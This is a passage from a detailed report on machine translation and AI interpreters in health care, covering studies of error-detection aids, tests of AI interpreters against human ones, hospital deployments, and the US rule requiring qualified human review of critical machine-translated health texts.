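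Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared this aid with back-translation. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate. They first decided unaided whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 30 decided again with a quality label, and 35 with a back-translation.

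The labels came from the model COMET-QE, which gives scores from -1 to 1. To set the cut-offs, the researchers had a bilingual physician judge 125 other sentences. Translations that scored above 0.101 were labeled "consistent" with the original, and those that scored below 0.072 were labeled as missing significant parts of the meaning. But bilingual physicians found 4 of the 14 "consistent" translations inadequate and 1 of the 4 with the worst label adequate. Two of the nine translations that they thought posed at least a moderate clinical risk had been labeled "consistent".

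The quality labels improved the physicians' decisions overall, on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation did not improve them overall, but it was much better at exposing dangerous errors. When a sentence telling the patient how to take two antibiotics was badly translated, 94% of physicians who saw a back-translation withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw a label. Neither aid worked well for a faulty translation of "avoid taking NSAIDs (ibuprofen, naproxen) and Aspirin for pain", which only 31% and 23% withheld, respectively.

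Even so, the physicians had more confidence in the quality labels (2.6 out of 5) than in Google Translate's back-translations (1.6). The researchers had asked them to ignore legal concerns and assume an interpreter had already explained the instructions, so they may have been more willing to share translations than they would be at work.

Google Translate and quality estimation have improved since 2023, but some weaknesses have persisted. *M²PO* (2025) reports that two leading quality estimation models did much worse when a test included fluent translations that left something out. Oksanen cites another test in which a strong model missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites.

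He also trained a language model to read the original and the translation together and describe any difference. It caught 91% of the errors he planted, but only 62% of changed units, such as newton metres becoming newtons. When he checked a sample of its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false. A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught the changed units, but also raised alerts over harmless differences in how people write numbers.

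### Asking questions about the translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, turned the comparison between the original and the back-translation into a set of questions. Their method, AskQE, works as follows:

1. A language model breaks the English sentence into separate facts, and another program discards any that the sentence does not support.
2. A language model (Llama 3) uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions, usually about three.
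3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama 3 answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. The software compares the answers. It can show them to the user in a table or average their similarity into a score.

Suppose the original is "Take one tablet twice a day with food for seven days", and the translation says to take it on an empty stomach. If the back-translation preserves the error, the sender might see this:

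| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How often should the patient take a tablet? | Twice a day | Twice a day |
| How should the patient take it? | With food | On an empty stomach |
| For how long? | Seven days | Seven days |

The table shows the sender what the patient would get wrong. But if the back-translation repairs the error, all the answers will match and AskQE will miss it. It can also miss an error that none of the questions covers, and it has trouble detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". It can reject a correct translation if the back-translation introduces a mistake, or if the two answers say the same thing in different words.

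The researchers argued that a good back-translation system is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add some, which would make AskQE too cautious. Oksanen's results suggest that this depends on how developers trained the back-translation system.

The researchers then simulated decisions to accept or reject biomedical translations in which professionals had marked the errors. Decisions based on AskQE scores agreed with the professionals' markings 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score based on back-translation alone and 63.8% for xCOMET, a leading quality estimation model. The best version of AskQE compared answers by counting shared words, while a version that compared their meanings did no better than xCOMET.

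AskQE also separated minor errors from serious ones more clearly when the errors were artificial. When the researchers planted errors, its average score was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for altered meanings. In the biomedical translations, which contained real errors, the average was 0.74 where the worst error was trivial and 0.69 where it was critical.

### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested the question table and three other aids on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. The participants imagined that they wanted to pass official COVID-19 guidance on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, and for each one chose "safe to share as-is" or "needs bilingual review before sharing". Then they saw an aid and decided again.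 Five bilingual people had already judged the translations, and by majority vote ten were safe and ten needed review.

Each participant had the same kind of aid throughout. One group saw coloured highlights on Spanish words that xCOMET had marked as errors. Another read a short explanation by Llama 3 of how good the translation was. The others saw either a back-translation by Google Translate or a table of AskQE questions and answers. Each group made 360 decisions:

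| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong decisions put right | Right decisions turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 |

Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. The highlights marked words that participants could not read, which one participant called "so pointless". People who used the question table were the most accurate, but they had also done best unaided. Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points with the question table and by 11.3 with back-translation, so the study gives little reason to prefer either. No group decided a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the decision.

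The explanations helped participants correct as many wrong decisions as the question table did. But participants who read them also abandoned 21% of their correct decisions, compared with 12% for back-translation and 12% for the question table. They still rated the explanations just as helpful as those two aids. "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish," one wrote. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, whose explanations might mislead people less often. Even so, someone who cannot check a translation cannot easily check an explanation of it.

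Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Unaided, they shared 73% of the good translations but held back only 51% of the faulty ones. With the question table, these figures rose to 85% and 69%, so participants still shared almost a third of the faulty translations.

### When most translations are correct

Half the translations in this experiment were faulty, far more than a sender would get from good software in a widely spoken language. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier test of Google Translate on discharge instructions, in which 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones could have caused significant clinical harm.

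Suppose that a hospital translates 1,000 sentences and 5% of them are faulty. That makes 950 good sentences and 50 faulty ones. If the staff made decisions at the same rates as the participants, the results would be:

| Aid | Good sentences shared | Faulty sentences held back | False warnings (of 950) | Errors passed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% | 254 | 25 |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% | 235 | 23 |
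| Model's explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% | 276 | 16 |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% | 185 | 19 |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% | 144 | 16 |

Staff using the question table would hold back 178 sentences, of which 144 (81%) would be correctly translated. In the experiment, where half the translations were faulty, only 18% of the warnings would be false. The share is higher at the hospital because it has nineteen times as many good sentences as faulty ones. The table would distinguish good from faulty translations equally well in both settings.

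The warnings would still be useful to a hospital with a bilingual reviewer. She would find 34 of the 50 errors by reading the 178 flagged sentences, whereas 178 sentences chosen at random would contain about 9. A hospital without a reviewer would withhold 144 good sentences, and about 2% of the sentences it shared would be faulty.

False warnings are a bigger problem for whole pages. If each correct sentence has a 15.2% chance of a false warning, and the chances are independent, a page of ten correct sentences has about an 81% chance of getting at least one. Staff would then have to send most pages for review or start ignoring the warnings.

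*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Software translated them back into Pali. The 600 that came back least like the original included 67% of the major errors, but 77% of those 600 had no major error. About 7% of all the translations had a major error, even though the researchers had deliberately included many risky ones.

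Staff might also behave differently from the participants. If nineteen out of twenty translated sentences are good, staff may get used to sharing them, which would reduce false warnings but let more errors through. But a hospital whose software was as unreliable as the Somali translation that Martos and colleagues tested would do better to send everything for review.

### Real errors and real recipients

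It is uncertain how well the results of the sharing experiment apply to real translations. Ki and colleagues took professional translations and had GPT-4o alter most of them, for example by leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning. From 40 candidates they kept 20 on which the bilingual judges largely agreed, so the items were probably more clear-cut than the errors a hospital would meet. They also tested only English and Spanish, which share many words, so a participant who knew no Spanish could recognise some medical terms in the translation, which would not be possible in Chinese.

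In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists correct DeepL's English translations of 310 German radiology reports. DeepL is a commercial translation service. The researchers also tested whether automatic scores and language models could identify the reports that needed review. They concluded that such translations still need expert review.

Another limit is that the sender decides for the recipient. A doctor who shares a badly translated leaflet may lead the patient to take the wrong dose, while one who withholds a good translation may send her home with nothing she can read. The patient might weigh those risks differently, but she doesn't see the aid or the doubts it raised. Ki and colleagues' participants also decided on behalf of someone else, an imaginary neighbour.

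Ki and colleagues note that recipients would need different aids. A back-translation into English is useless to a patient who cannot read English, but an explanation could be in her own language. Highlights might work better for her than for the sender, since they would mark words she can read. Carpuat and colleagues describe how some readers already compare translations from two different systems. A patient whose two Vietnamese versions differed on ibuprofen would know to call the hospital, although both systems could make the same mistake.

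## AI interpreters in conversations between patients and clinicians

Interpreters translate speech rather than text. In a hospital conversation, the clinician and the patient must act on the interpreter's words within seconds, and the patient leaves with no written translation that a bilingual neighbour could check. Some hospitals now use AI interpreters on phones, tablets or handheld devices for some of this work.

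### From one voice to another

A typical AI interpreter is a chain of programs. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, describe the five stages of an app developed at their own university health centre in Houston:

1. A microphone records the speaker.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
3. Another program corrects the text, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary.
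4. Machine translation software translates the corrected text.
5. A synthetic voice reads out the translation.

Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can affect every later stage. If a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" in a noisy room and the software writes "fifty", the patient will hear an accurate translation of the wrong dose. Accents and unfinished sentences also cause recognition errors. The third stage can correct a misheard drug name, but it may also replace a patient's unusual description of a symptom with a more common one. Ambiguous words can cause translation errors, and the synthetic voice may misplace pauses or stress.

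Small error rates add up over the course of a conversation. If speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis each handled 98% of remarks without a serious error, and the errors were independent, about 94% of remarks would pass through all three steps without one. A conversation of 30 remarks would then have an 84% chance of containing at least one serious error.

The doctor and patient may not notice a mistranslation, because a wrong question can still get a plausible answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether the patient takes anything to thin her blood, but the translation asks about slimming pills. She says no, and the doctor writes down that she takes no blood thinners. LingualAI shows the recognised words and the translation on a screen, so the doctor could catch a misrecognised word such as "fifty" in the English text, but he could not see that the translation had changed his question.

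When a doctor mentions "discharge", a human interpreter can stop to ask whether the doctor means going home or fluid from a wound, and can tell the doctor if the patient looks puzzled. Developers could program an AI interpreter to ask such questions too, but it would have to recognise that a remark was ambiguous.

An interpreter's error can also remain in the clinical notes after the conversation ends. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested software that listens to consultations and writes these notes. In simulated English and Spanish consultations, the software copied interpreters' errors into the notes, where the next doctor could mistake them for the patient's own words.

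### St James's Hospital in Dublin

In *Lost in translation*, a December column for the Irish Times, Emerson (2026) presented AI translation in health care as good news. He argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The newspaper filed the column under St James's Hospital, the largest acute general hospital in Ireland.

Neither St James's nor the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, appears to have published an account of who approved a tool, how anyone tested it or what they found. *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026) describes procurement documents that the hospital published in the summer of 2026, which invited IT companies to offer an unspecified "technological solution" by 22 July.

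St James's had booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and mostly for less than an hour. It wanted a tool that frontline staff could use at once when they urgently needed to make themselves understood. Staff would also use it in short appointments to ask quick questions about a patient's medical history. The tool had to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context and comply with European data protection law. The hospital would then choose a supplier based on cost and functionality. Mc Donagh does not report how the hospital would measure translation quality, or whether a tool would have to pass in each language.

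The intended uses are brief, but some are risky. "Are you allergic to penicillin?" is a quick question about medical history, and a wrong answer could kill the patient.

A tool that works for short questions in Ukrainian in an emergency department may still fail when a doctor explains a cancer diagnosis in Somali, even though Emerson is right that emergency departments are hard places to interpret because they are noisy and people are in a hurry. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up about 70% of the bookings at St James's. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, needed interpreters in 64 languages over 17 months. A hospital that tested a tool only in its five most common languages would learn little about how well it served patients who speak other languages.

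In an earlier example from Northern Ireland, Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) announced a pilot in two emergency departments and local GP practices, using a handheld device that translates up to 108 languages. The trust's Promoting Wellbeing team and primary care teams introduced the device. While the pilot was still running, the trust said the device was helping to improve communication.

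### Two tests against human interpreters

Singh and colleagues compared LingualAI with certified interpreters on three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the translations on a five-point scale, without knowing which were the app's. As in the Seattle test of discharge instructions, the researchers decided in advance how far below the interpreters the app could score. They allowed up to 0.30 points, including the margin of error, based partly on the judgement of clinician-evaluators.

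The app passed on medical terminology (a gap of 0.07 points) and meaning (0.13). It failed on clarity (0.50), cultural appropriateness (0.39), fluency (1.13) and the raters' confidence in using the translation clinically (0.61). When the researchers applied a stricter limit of 0.20 to two of the scripts, the app passed only on terminology. The raters agreed poorly with one another, scoring 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

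The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to deliver each translation. In a conversation of 30 remarks, the doctor and patient would spend almost five minutes waiting. But ten minutes of conversation with the app cost three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

No patients took part, and the scripts were tidier than real speech. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a critique of automatic scores for interpreting, describes earlier research in which consultations using speech translation went best when people spoke plainly and in full sentences, which someone in pain may not do. The critique therefore distinguishes between conveying the meaning accurately and being fit for purpose.

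In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) used real speech, including "ums" and half-sentences. They took 14 passages, averaging 79 words, from recordings of doctors talking to patients. A researcher read each passage aloud to the Google Translate app, and human interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators then put all the results back into English. A clinician who did not know which translations came from the app judged whether the errors mattered clinically.

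| Language | Passages with a clinically significant error: Google Translate | Passages with a clinically significant error: interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one passage, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who heard that could skip her medicine on days when she had a headache.

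Fourteen passages per language are too few for a precise error rate, and some of the errors may have come from the translation back into English. The interpreters had completed four-week courses but did not hold the national certification. The Amharic interpreter did little better than the app, so a hospital that relies on human interpreters has to check their quality too.

Neither study measured the interpreter's ability to stop and ask for clarification, because the interpreters worked on set passages outside a live conversation. The gap between human and machine could be wider in a consultation. Newer systems may narrow it, but Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, found much less research on live speech translation in health care than on written translation.

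### Which conversations to give to a machine

Interpreters' organisations and health services have begun to write rules. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, an American group that includes interpreters, language companies and technology vendors, published guidance in 2024 based on four principles: the user's autonomy, safety, transparency about quality, and accountability for errors. The principles do not specify which conversations a machine may interpret. In its 2018 guidance for primary care, NHS England advised against automated services such as Google Translate because there was no assurance of their quality.

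Some English hospitals now use AI interpreting tools in addition to human interpreters. The Hillingdon Hospitals' *Additional translation tool supports better patient care* describes CardMedic, which combines a library of ready-made clinical phrases in over 50 languages with live machine translation. Vendors usually intend their tools only for routine conversations. Birmingham company Word360 offers NHS staff an AI interpreter in more than 100 languages, which IT Brief UK reports is meant for check-ins, standard instructions and managing appointments.

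Monash Health, a hospital network in Melbourne, is testing an AI translation tool in ten languages with Heidi, the company that makes it. The network promises in *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* to keep professional interpreters for complex care and sensitive conversations. Monash Health has not yet reported results.

Such a line is harder to keep to once people are talking. A patient checking in for a routine appointment may mention chest pain, and the clinician has to notice that the conversation has changed and call a human interpreter. If the software has mistranslated "chest pain", the clinician may never find out.

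Singh and colleagues propose that certified interpreters should monitor the machine's translations in real time and step in when necessary. The system would call on them for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms and translations in which it had low confidence, and whenever a user asked. The confidence check would miss wrong translations that the system had rated with high confidence. An interpreter who was watching might catch those, but the hospital would need one who knew the language and was free at that moment, so it would lose much of the saving in money and time.

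### What interpreters object to, and what patients get without them

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, collects cases in which machine translation did harm. Most come from policing and the media, and one of the police cases bears directly on medical consent. In 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search his car. The Spanish, *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed and the trooper found drugs, but a federal court threw out the evidence because the driver had not given clear consent. A surgeon who used the same tool to ask for permission to operate could also get a patient's agreement to a mistranslated question.

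Interpreters have a financial stake in this argument, and many already work on poor terms. The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026) reports that they earn as little as €11 a day when a court case is postponed at short notice. Their stake doesn't make the errors less real, and Feinberg and colleagues found similar ones in a study not run by an interpreters' body.

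The usual reply is that the patient's real alternative is a relative, a free phone app or a long wait. There is good evidence that this happens. Imperial College London's *AI to improve hospital discharge communication* reports that hospitals in north-west London often give discharge information in English or through unverified informal translation. University of Limerick researchers warn in *AI translation is replacing interpreters in GP care* (2025) that many doctors in Ireland use Google Translate when they cannot find an interpreter.

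Better human interpreting services can shorten the wait for an interpreter. Northern Ireland's health interpreting service received 133,059 requests in the year to March 2026 and could not fill 5,991 of them, or 4.5%, according to BSO (2026), the body that runs it. These figures exclude cases where staff never requested an interpreter. In Australia, Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare* announced a trial of human interpreters by video in a Brisbane emergency department. It cited a similar trial in another state, where patients waited an average of 36 seconds. Metro North was promoting its own service, but a hospital should at least find out what video interpreters would cost before it compares a machine with a wait of several hours.

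Neither of the two American tests compared an app with a patient's relative, so the results do not show in which languages an app would make fewer errors.

### Safety gates

A tool can also do well on average while failing at the one thing that matters most. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, published online in October, proposes a way to prevent this. It covers voice systems in health care generally, including AI interpreters. A hospital would test a system in six areas:

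- whether it recognises the words that matter clinically
- whether it preserves what the speaker meant
- whether its content fits local clinical practice
- whether it recognises danger and can pass the patient to a human who is actually available
- whether the patient understands what she hears and can act on it
- how the organisation governs the system across all of these

Before testing, the hospital would define the intended use, and clinicians would decide which failures are critical. Some requirements would then be "non-compensatory" safety gates, meaning that good results elsewhere could not make up for failing one.

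Suppose a system scores 4.9 out of 5 in five areas and 2.5 in recognising danger. Its average is 4.5, so it passes if the hospital requires only that average, but fails if the hospital also requires at least 4 in every area. Hussein's own example is a hypothetical Somali-language system that follows up patients after surgery. It scores well on average but misses a red flag, a symptom that needs urgent attention, and the hospital does not deploy it.

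The choice of required criteria can decide whether a system passes. LingualAI would pass if the criteria were terminology and meaning, but fail if they included clarity.

Testing a gate also takes many dangerous cases. If a system catches all ten red flags in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, testers would need it to catch about 300 red flags in a row. Collecting that many cases would be hard in Somali, and harder in a language with few speakers nearby.

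A strict gate could also leave Somali speakers with only a relative to interpret, or no one, while Spanish speakers get the new tool. A hospital could respond by paying for more Somali interpreters, but the gate would not require it to. Hussein sets no universal thresholds and calls the framework an untested proposal. It is not yet known whether the framework is practical or would make patients safer.

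### Whether the patient can choose

A patient may not realise that the interpreter is a machine, especially if she hears a natural voice through a phone. Monash Health does not explain in its announcement whether staff will tell patients, or in which language. Mc Donagh mentions no requirement in the St James's procurement documents that patients be told. According to Nguyen's *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026), US federal regulators chose in 2024 not to require hospitals to tell patients about machine translation.

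Patients at Hillingdon can still have an in-person interpreter if they want one, and the hospital's announcement directs readers to its patient advice team. But the announcement is in English, so the patients who most need to know about this choice may not be able to read it.

Asking the patient through the app does not solve the problem, because the software may mistranslate "Would you prefer a human interpreter?", and her answer would then mean no more than the Kansas driver's did. Human translators could instead translate the question in advance and record it in each language for patients who cannot read. The HSE already gives Irish emergency departments a similar resource, a multilingual aid that staff can use before they request an interpreter or while they wait for one.

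Staff asking a patient whether she would accept an AI interpreter would also have to tell her how long she would wait for a human one. She might accept the machine if a person would take three hours to arrive, but refuse it if one could join by video in a minute. She might also accept it for questions about where it hurts but want a person when the doctor explains the operation, so staff would need to ask her again when the conversation changed.

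## The American rule that a human translator must review critical health texts

In the United States, a federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), requires health organisations to have a qualified human translator review certain machine translations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in May 2024 among new rules for carrying out Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes on several grounds, including national origin, which can cover a person's language.

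The rule applies to HHS's own health programmes, to the insurance marketplaces that the Act created, and to any health programme that receives federal money. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, conclude that this covers nearly every organisation in the health care system, including hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes, insurers and the state agencies that run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rule therefore covers a Medicaid agency's letter about someone's coverage as well as a hospital's discharge sheet. It applies only when the covered organisation uses machine translation, so it does not cover a patient who translates an English page with an app on her own phone.

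### When a translator has to review the text

The government's online edition of its regulations gives the current wording, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. Limited English proficiency is the term in US law for a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand English. A translator must review the machine's work in any of three situations:

- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of someone with limited English proficiency
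- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Any one of these conditions is enough to require review. "Take one tablet, not two" is neither complex nor technical, but a mistake could hurt someone, so a human translator must check it. A 2024 letter from the HHS civil rights office to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, is less clear. It joins the three conditions with "or" when describing texts that need no review, so a hasty reader could think a text is exempt just because it contains no technical language. The regulation prevails because the letter is guidance and does not bind the public.

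A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. She must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary and without omissions or additions, and she must follow the profession's accepted ethics, including confidentiality. The definition does not name a particular examination or certificate, but HHS warns that a worker's own claim to be fluent is not sufficient, so a nurse cannot be given the page just because she speaks Vietnamese.

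The regulation does not specify when the review must happen. In the letter, HHS accepts that in an emergency the review may have to come after the translation is used, "as soon as practicable". Its example is an ambulance technician who uses machine translation to talk to a patient while someone looks for an interpreter. This implies that review normally comes before the patient gets the text.

It is unclear how the rule applies to AI interpreters. In its letter, HHS describes machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor read the rule as covering speech as well. Nguyen finds that the regulations do not clearly include or exclude AI. No translator could review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it. However, another paragraph of the same regulation requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is required, and a qualified interpreter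 must, by definition, follow interpreters' ethics. A hospital that offered only an app would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

### A discharge sheet, an appointment reminder and a consent form

A discharge sheet that explains how to take a blood thinner and when to come back clearly needs review, because accuracy is essential and some of the language is technical. The requirement applies to every language, including Spanish, in which software has come close to the quality of professional translation.

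The exception for emergencies does not easily cover a patient who is well enough to go home, even at two in the morning with no translator on duty. In the pilot that gave Claude's Spanish translations to emergency patients, a Spanish-speaking physician checked each one within 24 hours. A hospital that wanted to make this routine would have to show that the physician was a qualified translator and that the rule allows a check after the patient has left.

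The regulation does not appear to require a second review of a paragraph that a translator has already approved. To reduce the work, a hospital could therefore keep a library of approved paragraphs and send the translator only what the clinician typed for that patient. It would have to stop the software from translating the approved paragraphs again, since the new version might differ from the approved one.

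An appointment reminder is harder to classify. "Your appointment is at 8 on Thursday at the eye clinic" contains no technical language, and the hospital might decide that accuracy is not essential because the patient can call to check. But a patient who comes on the wrong day may wait months for another appointment, which affects her access to care. If the reminder also tells her not to eat after midnight before an operation, accuracy clearly matters. HHS advises hospitals that send a text without review to warn the patient that the translation may contain errors. A hospital could avoid the question by having a translator approve the reminder once in each language and using ordinary software to fill in the date.

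A consent form for surgery needs review because it concerns the patient's rights and is full of technical language. Hospitals usually have more time to review it, since most plan such operations in advance. The hospital also needs a qualified interpreter for the conversation, because language services must protect the patient's ability to make her own decisions. HHS explains that the interpreter has to convey a proposed treatment so that the patient fully understands what will follow if she accepts or refuses it.

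### What the rule leaves to the hospital

The regulation requires language services to be "accurate and timely", but sets no acceptable error rate and no test that software must pass. A hospital may use a very poor system as long as a qualified translator reviews the critical texts. A translator would have had to correct almost every section of the Somali machine translations that Martos and colleagues tested in Seattle. A hospital whose software makes fewer errors than its translators must still pay them to check those texts.

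The regulation also does not define a review. A hospital could claim that a translator had reviewed a text whether they compared every sentence with the English or only skimmed the translation for odd wording and missed a dropped "not". A translator with forty pages to review by the end of a shift may check less thoroughly than the editors in Brewster and colleagues' test.

The hospital also makes the first decision about which texts are critical. It must write language access procedures and train staff to follow them, though HHS only encourages it to adopt a formal language access plan. The civil rights office may later disagree with the hospital's decision. When the office judges whether a hospital has given meaningful access, it must give substantial weight to how important the particular communication is to the patient, and it also considers how effective the hospital's written procedures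 are. A hospital that classes appointment reminders as routine may not learn whether the office agrees until someone complains.

### Finding out that nobody reviewed the text

A patient cannot tell from the page whether a translator has reviewed it. HHS recommends a warning for texts that need no review, but a hospital that skips a required review is unlikely to print a warning that draws attention to the fact.

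The patient will receive a notice that free language help is available. Hospitals must attach it to discharge papers, consent forms and several other kinds of documents, in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people with limited English proficiency in the state. The regulation also lets her decline language assistance. But neither the notice nor the right to decline lets her know that a machine produced the page she was given.

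If she does suspect something, she can complain to the HHS civil rights office, or to the hospital itself, which must have a grievance procedure if it employs 15 or more people. In some circumstances she can sue. Youdelman and de Kervor's organisation, the National Health Law Program, campaigns for access to health care. It commissioned a study of malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009. The study found 35 cases that involved significant language barriers and together cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them the provider had not used a competent interpreter. These cases are much older than the review rule, and they concern people who discovered that something had gone wrong.

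An investigator would have to rely mainly on the hospital's records. Section 92.201 does not itself require hospitals to record who reviewed which translation. Dynamic Language's *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557* claims that most organisations could not show from their records which texts a human had reviewed. Dynamic Language sells translation services and gains if hospitals worry about this, so the claim needs better evidence. It is plausible, though, at least where clinicians use Google Translate without the hospital's approval.

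Even without such records, an investigator could check whether translators had enough time to review the texts. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, editors took an average of 7.1 minutes to correct a text of about 75 words. At that speed, 1,000 such texts a month would take about 118 hours. If a hospital had paid for only 20 hours of translators' time, either the translators worked much faster than those editors or most of the texts were sent out unread.

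### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The review requirement remains in force. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, in October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rules only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision does not list Section 92.201 among the vacated provisions. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rules' protections against discrimination based on national origin.

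The December 2024 language letter also appears to remain in effect. In January 2026 the civil rights office rescinded earlier documents on subjects such as abortion, foster care and COVID vaccines, but the letter was not among those listed in HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026).

HHS has since put another Section 1557 proposal on its regulatory agenda. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, written before HHS had published the proposal's text, predicts that it will probably change the wording on sex discrimination. That would leave the translation rule unchanged, but an advocacy group's prediction is weak evidence of what HHS will propose.

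A change to the regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and for decades HHS read it as covering policies that harm one group more than others, whatever the intention. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. HHS will still treat statistical differences as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

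Hospitals that give Khmer speakers worse instructions usually do so unintentionally, by buying software that works badly in Khmer and not checking it. Disparate impact rules were meant to cover such conduct. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Now that the regulation is gone too, people with such claims effectively have no recourse under that law, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS's older advice on language access is also in doubt, because the department's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* bases the duty to help people with limited English on a provision that seems to be among those removed.

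LeadingAge adds that the July change is limited to Title VI. The review requirement therefore matters more now, because a violation can be shown without proving intent or a difference between groups. If accuracy was essential and no qualified translator reviewed the text, the hospital broke the rule. The requirement may also be more open to legal challenge, because Section 1557 itself does not mention translators. HHS wrote the requirement to carry out the section's ban on discrimination, and a hospital could argue in court that the ban covers only intentional discrimination and cannot support a rule about checking translations.

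### English as the official language

Other federal policy has moved away from translation since March 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order making English the official language. The order applies to federal agencies, not to hospitals, and does not require those agencies to withdraw anything they offer in other languages. Later that month the Department of Justice withdrew its 2002 guidance on language access for the organisations it funds. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

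In July 2025 the Justice Department told agencies how to carry out the order. *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order* describes an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" and put the money into teaching English. Where agencies do translate, the department favours AI-assisted translation. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) notes that the department's memo does not mention human review, although the government's own guide to AI translation tells agencies to involve people. Sonny Hashmi, a former General Services Administration official who now works for a software company, told Nextgov that accuracy generally falls in legal and policy documents. He worried that someone who misunderstood a form could lose a benefit they were owed.

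The Department of Justice had promised fuller guidance within 180 days, by January 2026. New guidance came on 12 November 2026. Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes one sentence from it, via the Washington Sun: "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English." The public can comment until 11 January 2027, according to Williams's *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (2026). Members of Congress introduced the Language Access for All Act in July 2026, but the bill has no legal force unless it is enacted.

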